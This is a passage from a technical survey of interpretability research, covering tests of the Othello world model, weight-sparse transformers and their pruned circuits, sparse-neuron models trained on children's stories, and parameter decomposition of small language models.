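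These results connect attention to legal play, but the causal interpretation depends on a doubtful assumption. The method uses only the last layer's attention and treats the values at different positions as independent, although seven earlier layers have already moved information between positions. A clear pattern may indicate that the model is handling a game well without showing cause and effect.

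### Tests of whether the state is coherent

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game where players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

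They therefore test longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. If two openings lead to the same board, the model should accept the same continuations after both (compression). If the boards differ and a continuation is legal on just one of them, the model should accept it only after the opening that leads to that board (distinction).

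| Othello model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Vafa and colleagues also let each model play out games while sometimes replacing its move with another legal one. With a 10% chance of replacement at each move, the random-game model still finished 97% of games without an illegal move, while the championship model did so in only 5%.

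The tests are harder on the championship model because it learned to predict good moves. It can give a legal but bad move a probability below 1%, and its predictions for the same board may reasonably differ if the openings suggest different players. The replacements are also unlike its training data, whereas the other model was trained only on random moves. Still, an illegal move is an error under any strategy. The probe results also indicate that the championship model's representation of the board is less accurate. Even the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board.

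The random-game model passes these tests, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained new Othello models on random games, then fine-tuned them on small datasets that arbitrarily labeled each board 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, no better than a transformer that had never seen Othello before fine-tuning. It scored 0.62 on giving different boards different answers, below the other transformer's 0.84. It was especially likely to give two different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves.

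The low score for telling boards apart is hard to interpret. A model with an accurate linear representation of the board would tend to give similar answers for boards that differ in only a few squares, and such boards often have the same legal moves. The failure to treat identical boards alike is a more serious problem, because a model that relied only on the board would have to treat them the same. Even so, the board may still be available in the activations, and fine-tuning may be picking up other information there, such as the order of the moves. Across five kinds of network, those with better scores were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which colour has more discs.

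Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the original claim with a wider range of models. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features and up to 99% accuracy. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. This result doesn't answer the objection from fine-tuning, which is about whether a model relies on the board when it learns something new.

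## Weight-sparse transformers: training most connections to be zero

Researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but tracing how the model computes it is harder, partly because every MLP neuron reads from all 512 dimensions of the residual stream and writes back to all of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid such dense connections by training GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

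Weight sparsity is meant to discourage superposition, because a neuron needs a weight on every dimension that a feature is spread across. When weights are scarce, the model can use fewer of them by giving the feature its own dimension. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limits how many neurons can be active at once.

### The training step

Most of the models have 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and heads of only 16 dimensions. By the formula 12 × layers × width², the layers have about 403 million weights, of which a model at the sparsest setting would keep about 400,000. Training is ordinary except for one extra operation after each optimiser update:

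```python
optimizer.step()
with torch.no_grad():
    for W in weights:                        # every matrix, embeddings included
        k = max(1, int(keep * W.numel()))    # keep falls from 1 to, say, 0.001
        cutoff = W.abs().flatten().topk(k).values[-1]
        W[W.abs() < cutoff] = 0
```

The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. (The code omits a rule that keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron.) A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimiser still computes its gradient, but a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore the possible patterns of connections very efficiently.

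They also changed the architecture in a few ways. They used RMSNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would make zeros in the residual stream nonzero. They also added a dense table with an entry for each pair of tokens, and the model adds the current token's entries to the logits. The table plays the same role as the direct path in Elhage and colleagues' models, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, roughly ten times the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest model of this size. The table is easy to interpret, but it contains a large part of what the model has learned.

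### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. In another, a variable starts as a set or a string, and many tokens later the model has to choose between `.add` and `+=`. In others, it has to decide whether a loop needs `in` or a colon, or which variable comes last in `x, y = y, x`.

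For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes in their circuits are much smaller than the 26 attention heads that make up Wang and colleagues' circuit. A node is a neuron, one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one dimension and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

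The search puts a switch on every node. Turning a switch off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text, for every prompt and position. Gradient descent sets the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. A switch that is only on or off has no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It then adjusts the number of nodes left on until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token. Gao and colleagues repeated this search with 256 combinations of settings for each model and task.

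The main result is that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on the task collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuit.

The paper's main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models by definition. If ten nodes feed ten others, there are 100 edges between them in a dense model, where every weight is nonzero, but perhaps only a handful in a sparse one. So although the sparse circuits are 16 times smaller by this measure, they don't necessarily have 16 times fewer nodes.

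For a model with a fixed total number of weights, keeping fewer of them nonzero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since those weights can be arranged in more ways. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

### Closing a string

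The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For example, after `print('hello`, the next token should be `')`. The opening `('` and its double-quoted counterpart `("` are each one token.

1. The token embedding marks single quotes in one dimension of the residual stream and double quotes in another.
2. In the first layer, two MLP neurons combine these marks. One neuron is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records which kind.
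3. In layer 10, counting from zero, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is about the same at every position. The head therefore attends from the end of the text to the opening quote, ignores `hello` and copies the quote type.
4. The copied value is negative, which favours `')` over `")`.

Because the detector is separate from the type, the head can find the quote whatever its type. In a dense model, a researcher would have to disentangle the two from a head's full key and value matrices.

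Gao and colleagues also tested the claim about the query on ordinary code. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The constant therefore recovers most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss. One node that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings throughout the training text, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this node as a clear example, and not all nodes are as consistent.

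A second circuit, similar in structure to an induction head, tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the code defines the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to that token and copies the type to the later position.

### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, a simple list such as `[1, 2` has to end with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The correct ending depends on how many brackets are open, which the model estimates with an average.

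The embedding of `[` writes to three dimensions of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 combines them into a value that is high at every open bracket. Its queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all positions and writes the average to dimension 1,249. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to this average, using an attention sink, a learned constant that can absorb its attention. If the average is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. If it is high enough, the head attends to the text and raises the logit of `]]`.

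Unlike a count, an average depends on the length of the text. In a made-up example, one open bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates a simple list from a nested one. But two open brackets among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as a simple one.

Gao and colleagues made this prediction from the circuit, then tested it on the full model. The model failed on long nested lists, as predicted, and the failures tracked the activation in dimension 1,249. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake by putting a comment with unmatched open brackets before a simple list, which led the model to close the list with `]]`.

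These tests are better evidence than the circuit's low loss because they run the whole model on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may average in the same way, though long lists could be hard for other reasons.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, a step that they warn can hide superposition. Their counts of how many edges join each circuit's parts to the rest of the network give an idea of how hard it would be to find the circuit without already knowing the task:

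| Circuit | Parts described | Edges joining them to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the description |

They are optimistic about doing this for the string circuit but expect it to be difficult for the bracket circuit.

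### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A search that tries many combinations of switches might find a subset of nodes that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short children's stories:

| Width | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
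|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Drori mostly reproduced the original result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third task. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so this advantage doesn't come from counting edges.

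Four more experiments suggest that the circuits can be misleading. The first used a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

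In the second, the full model had a head that attended strongly to the name, but the circuit kept none of the head's queries or keys, so the head attended uniformly. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large only at names. Third, some nodes changed function. For example, one node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

The last experiment found the most serious problem for anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour. The prompts were sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the answer by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second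 rule alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts because they used the second rule.

Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales it back up, which amplifies the small signal from the remaining nodes. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the width-3,072 model but worse in the width-1,024 model, so fixing the scale doesn't solve the problem.

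Unlike the original procedure, Drori's sets removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits for choosing a pronoun would then have had about 100 nodes. In a reply to the post, someone apparently from the original team said that averages had usually given smaller circuits in their experiments. The same person described the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change their behaviour as "very crisp".

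In another reply, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition (splitting a model's weights into simpler components) explained how such circuits can arise. With thousands of nodes to remove, the search can find removals whose side effects cancel out. The researcher proposed an adversarial test. After the experimenter picks the nodes to keep, a second optimisation chooses which of the others to remove and which to leave running, so as to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depended on a lucky combination of removals would fail this test.

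Gao and colleagues had written that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, the test Redwood Research applied to induction heads. Drori's results matter most for the claim about circuit size, which depends entirely on pruning, and less for the string and bracket circuits, where Gao's team also ran tests on the full model. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

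Comparing circuits between models involves further choices that can change the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in a dense model overlapped heavily with those in a 75% sparse one. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped much less, sometimes barely more than chance. A researcher could therefore conclude that the same two models share a circuit or that they don't, depending on which components they compared and how they broke ties.

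### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights in the full model, without pruning it. They removed a single weight and looked for the positions in a text where the predictions changed most. A large language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

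To score a function, they let the weight work only at the positions where the function returns true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They then did the same for all the other positions and called the result the inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight active only where the function returns true, and 2.009 with the weight active only where it returns false, the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, so here it is 0.9. They accept a description if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. A function that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

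The strictest version of the test scores each description on ten new pieces of text and requires a reliably high average:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

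The percentages cover only nonzero weights, sampled from the MLPs. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Pythia-70m is a pretrained model that predicts a much broader range of text. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

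In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss had robust descriptions. The dense models had very few such weights, as expected when many weights contribute to each function. Their low scores mean that single weights are the wrong units for explaining dense models, and other units might work better.

The test also allows only a narrow range of descriptions, because its functions use only nearby tokens and can't refer to meaning or grammar. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. A function that used only the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but one that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. The true share of weights with a simple description may therefore be higher than the test suggests. However, a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain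 what it does.

In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) introduced a public online viewer for the same model's MLP neurons and their connections. They advise caution because the work isn't fully validated.

### Cost and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The zeros save almost nothing on current hardware. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights are scattered irregularly and don't form solid blocks, so the program must either multiply all the zeros or use the slower units.

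Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. In a forum post about the work, Gao wrote that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly. The main hope is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which could reveal patterns to look for in other models.

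A second option is to train a sparse model as a stand-in for an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues connected the two with bridges, small learned maps placed before every attention block and every MLP. Half of each bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other half translates back. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

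They tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first task, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They moved the sparse model's quote-type dimension towards its single-quote value, passed the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second task, the code ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. They changed a dimension that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

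Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, the results show that a direction in the dense model's activations affects its output, but not that the dense model computes that direction with the same circuit as the sparse one. The two kinds of model also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, which is somewhat better evidence that they work alike. Their errors are correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different seeds, but models can make similar errors for different reasons.

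## Small language models used to test decomposition methods

Gao and colleagues changed how a model is trained to make its parts easier to understand. More often, researchers train a dense model in the usual way and then use a second program to split it into understandable parts. These decomposition methods are hard to check because nobody knows the true parts of a language model. A method can return thousands of understandable features that the model doesn't use. The parts of networks that only add numbers are better known, but a method that works on those networks may not work on language models. Some researchers have therefore trained small language models as test cases.

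The sparse autoencoder is a widely used method that tries to undo superposition. It rebuilds an activation vector x from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues write it as

x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

W_enc gives each of D features a score, where D is much larger than the model's width. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the output x̂ is a weighted sum of K directions plus a constant. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible.

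A transcoder has the same form, but it imitates a computation. It reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each of its features has an input direction, which triggers it, and an output direction, which it writes.

### Stories simple enough for a small model

Eldan and Li (2023) report in *TinyStories* that GPT-2 small rarely writes more than a few consistent words. They suspected that the breadth of ordinary training text caused this, because a model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts as well as learn English. So they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for many stories, so they included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words in each request, and often a feature such as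 a bad ending.

Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent, consistent stories from TinyStories, usually after less than a day of training on one GPU. In one test prompt, Lily's mother won't let her have a dog, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". A four-layer TinyStories model continued with "her dad for a cat". In the largest GPT-2's continuation, Lily asked her dad, who brought her a Chihuahua.

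TinyStories has flaws that matter for interpretability. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that 59% of its stories contain "once upon a time". Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese. Each generation prompt specified the initial letter and part of speech of the story's first word, which made the openings more varied. The dataset's most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", has a frequency of only 7.5%. Each story also has labels for properties such as topic and theme, which researchers can use to train probes.

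The SimpleStories models have 1.25 to 35 million parameters. Their vocabulary of 4,096 tokens keeps the embedding table small. TinyStories-33M uses GPT-2's larger vocabulary and, despite its name, has 68 million parameters when the embeddings are included.

Finke and colleagues tested whether the data affected what models learned by training a one-layer model on each dataset and reading the strongest links between a token and its successor from the weights. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link led from the start of a story to "once". Stray characters left in the data were involved in 6 to 10% of the strongest links, so a researcher who analyses such a model may spend time explaining a formatting error.

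Training on simple text also limits the circuits there are to find in a model. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) predicts that models trained on TinyStories will form simple circuits, such as one that identifies who receives an object, but not highly intricate ones.

### Neurons made sparse by design

Eldan and Li reported that the neurons and attention heads of their small models often had clear functions. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own TinyStories models with an MLP that pushes neurons to specialise:

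MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

A neuron's row of V_in is its key, which determines when it fires. Its column of V_out is its value, the vector it adds to the residual stream. At each position, only the K most active neurons may fire.

All the models have five layers and a width of 256. The MLPs have M times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, with M ranging from 1 to 64 in seven steps. K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, which makes 35 models. Their validation losses roughly follow

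loss = 1.696 / (M^0.038 · K^0.015)

By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues take this to suggest that very sparse models may not have to predict worse. The difference in width is larger when the comparison is with an ordinary dense model, however. Their main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, has 8,192 neurons per layer, while a dense model reaches the same loss with 1,024.

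The scores come from 100 neurons sampled from each model. GPT-4o-mini read the passages where a neuron fired most strongly and wrote a description. It then used only the description to predict whether the neuron fired in each of 20 new passages, half of which were positive examples. The average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for the dense model with the same loss. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, so extra width explains little of the gain. Guessing would score 0.5, so the sparse model's margin above chance was about 3.5 times that of the dense model with the same loss. The dense models' low scores also suggest that training on simple text isn't enough to make most neurons easy to describe.

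Some of the sparse neurons are very specific. One fires on the moral at the end of a story, and another on "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing".

The researchers also looked for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons were set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were removed. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach 95%, but for one prompt even 50 neurons were not enough.

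These circuits are small but incomplete. They count only MLP neurons, while the attention heads keep running. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, but removing them left 90% of the probability intact, so the model must have had other ways to reach the same word.

### Do transcoders recover the neurons better?

The sparse model gives decomposition methods something definite to find. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the MLP in layer 2, counting from zero. Both had 8,192 features and K = 8, like the MLP itself. For each true value vector, the researchers found the most similar learned output direction and averaged the cosine similarities:

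recovery = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value of neuron i and rⱼ is the output direction of feature j. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465, neither of which is close to 1. Because the score takes a maximum, even 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have an expected score of roughly 0.24.

The test may favour the transcoder, because its formula is almost the same as that of the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the autoencoder has advantages too. It sees the vector it must reproduce, and that vector is a sum of a few entries from a fixed dictionary, exactly as the method assumes. The transcoder also still did better than the autoencoder when they changed K to 4 or 16 and when they used two other sparsity rules, even though these changes meant it no longer matched the MLP exactly.

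This answers only part of the objection. An autoencoder can store the right dictionary but still fail to find the right entries. It must identify which 8 of 8,192 neurons fired from their summed output, using a single matrix multiplication. The value vectors overlap in 256 dimensions, so a neuron that didn't fire can get a higher score than one that fired weakly. The transcoder instead receives x, the same input that determines which neurons fire in the real MLP through the same kind of multiplication. Changing K or the sparsity rule doesn't remove that advantage. The result is good evidence that transcoders recover this kind of MLP better than autoencoders do, but weaker evidence about features that don't arise from a single MLP.

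Whether the neurons are ground truth is also debatable. The MLP's output is a sum of known vectors, but so is a dense MLP's, with more terms. The evidence that each term means something in the sparsely trained model is the average score of 0.866 and some neurons that the researchers inspected by hand. If several neurons always fired together for one concept, a method that found the concept as a whole would lose points for missing the individual neurons. The restriction applies only to the MLPs, so the test provides no known units for attention or the residual stream.

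In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its association from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, while each sparse neuron was spread over only about 20 dense ones. Much of this asymmetry arises because there are eight times as many sparse neurons. The weights are more informative than these counts. A dense neuron's weights resembled the weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Superposition predicts this pattern, which appears here in features that a model learned from text instead of ones that an experimenter defined.

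### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Autoencoders and transcoders are new networks trained to describe a model's activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and the model should need only a few of them for any input.

The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was impractical. Every piece was as large as the whole model, and the researcher had to choose in advance how many pieces an input would need. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces instead:

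W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A rank-one piece measures how much of direction v its input contains and writes that amount in direction u. The matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition. The method finds which pieces are needed for an input by weakening the others by random amounts and checking that the output stays the same.

On the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method used five of the 20 available pieces. Each of these five pointed in the same direction as one feature's weights (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and had almost exactly the right length. The earlier method's pieces were about 10% too short.

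Even toy models don't always have an agreed correct decomposition. In one, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions. The earlier method split the output matrix into about 100 mechanisms, one per function, while the newer one treated the whole matrix as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect. They now favour the single mechanism, partly because it reproduces the model more cleanly, so the newer method's result influenced which decomposition they consider correct.

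*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended the method to transformers. The original method predicted which pieces were needed at each position from that position alone. Whether a token matters often depends on the rest of the text, so Christensen and Smith added a small attention network to the predictor. They tested the new version on a two-layer model with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained a special token twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed the first copy.

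This task needs an induction head, and the decomposition found its two steps. The first layer's query, key and value matrices each needed one piece, as did the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five in use at a time, which makes sense because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The decomposed first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original's, but the final predictions barely changed. Christensen and Smith caution that the truth is hard to establish even for a transformer this small, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

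They also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing one or two of the resulting directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other.

### Decomposing a whole language model

The next version of the method covers all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four layers, six heads per layer and a width of 768 on part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces but did not split the token embedding table. Of these pieces, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position.

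The method works as follows.

1. It represents each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, which training makes as small as possible.
2. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position.
3. Each piece is multiplied by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere between.
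4. The model runs with the masked pieces, and the training loss penalises any change in its predictions.

For one matrix, the last two steps amount to two lines of PyTorch, leaving out the remainder:

```python
m = g + (1 - g) * r            # position, piece
out = ((h @ V) * m) @ U.T      # replaces h @ W.T
```

The stochastic method chose r at random. The new method also uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that change the predictions most. The adversary exposes pieces that seem unimportant only because their effects cancel when they are removed together. It also rules out a useless decomposition that memorises a separate piece for every text, because switching on the pieces for other texts would ruin the output.

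The full loss has five terms:

| Term | Penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | changed predictions | 0.5 |
| Adversarial masks | changed predictions | 0.5 |
| Importance | pieces marked as needed | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | pieces needed at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | weights that the pieces leave out | 10,000,000 |

For the third and fourth terms, let s_c be the sum of g^p for piece c over all n positions in a batch. Then

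importance = (1/n) Σ_c s_c
frequency = (1/n) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings s_c closer to a count of the positions where the piece matters. The frequency term discourages using one piece for two unrelated functions. Before averaging, the penalty for a piece needed at eight positions is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, while the combined penalty for two pieces needed at four positions each is about 18.6.

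The second network is much larger than the model it helps explain. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, and it can use later tokens, which the model can't. A network this powerful could make almost any set of pieces reproduce the right output by selecting which ones to use. The random and adversarial masks are meant to prevent this, so the decomposition's credibility depends on how well the pieces still reproduce the output under those masks.

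The results are mixed. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces on and no remainder, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the pieces of nonzero importance. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Settings found by adversarial search do more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search but 25.3 after 160. The search had to use the same settings for a whole batch of 128 texts, so the damage wasn't just due to the quirks of one text.

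They don't consider complete robustness desirable, because an adversary could change the output by adding up many tiny, harmless side effects. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough, but they expect that much more is achievable.

### How "princess" leads to "her"

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the pieces responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the fewest pieces that would preserve this one prediction. Without random or adversarial masks, the search found just six, which form two paths:

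- **Gender.** Two pieces in the layer 0 MLP respond to "princess" and, among other things, to female names. A value piece in layer 3 picks up their output at "princess", and an output piece writes it at "lost", where it raises "her". The head pieces that direct attention there are active on almost every token and simply look at recent positions.
- **Grammar.** Two pieces in the layer 2 MLP respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun.

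The gender path matters in the full model, where removing its last piece changes the top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost his crown", the search again found six pieces, but the gender path was less specific, responding in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the prince's six pieces, the model predicted "his", so it may treat "his" as the default unless something indicates a woman.

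The six pieces look like a complete explanation when the others are switched off. They then give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, but the adversary can reduce this to less than 0.0005 by partly switching on pieces that the search had marked as irrelevant. When the search had to withstand random and adversarial masks, it kept 150 pieces, including nearly all of the original six. Even then, the adversary lowered the probability to 0.443.

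Like Drori's pruned circuits, the short circuit can be misleading. It identifies paths that the model uses, but it leaves out most of what keeps the model from predicting other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits probably have the same flaw, since researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once.

The decomposition also suggests that attention heads can be the wrong units of analysis. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens. Both have weights in several heads, and removing their interaction weakens this behaviour in all the heads that had it. A researcher who looked only for the "previous-token head" would find the head where the behaviour is strongest and miss the others.

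Both pieces are active at nearly every position. This points to a weakness of the method, which separates mechanisms by finding inputs that require one but not the other. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expects the method to have trouble with several circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter decomposition with two kinds of transcoder, one that writes only to its own layer and one that can write to several. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than either transcoder for the same number of active parts. This held for all three ways they counted the parts.

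Parameter decomposition was trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to copy each layer's output. When the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions, parameter decomposition lost its clear advantage over them, but it still held up better when the test conditions differed from those in training.

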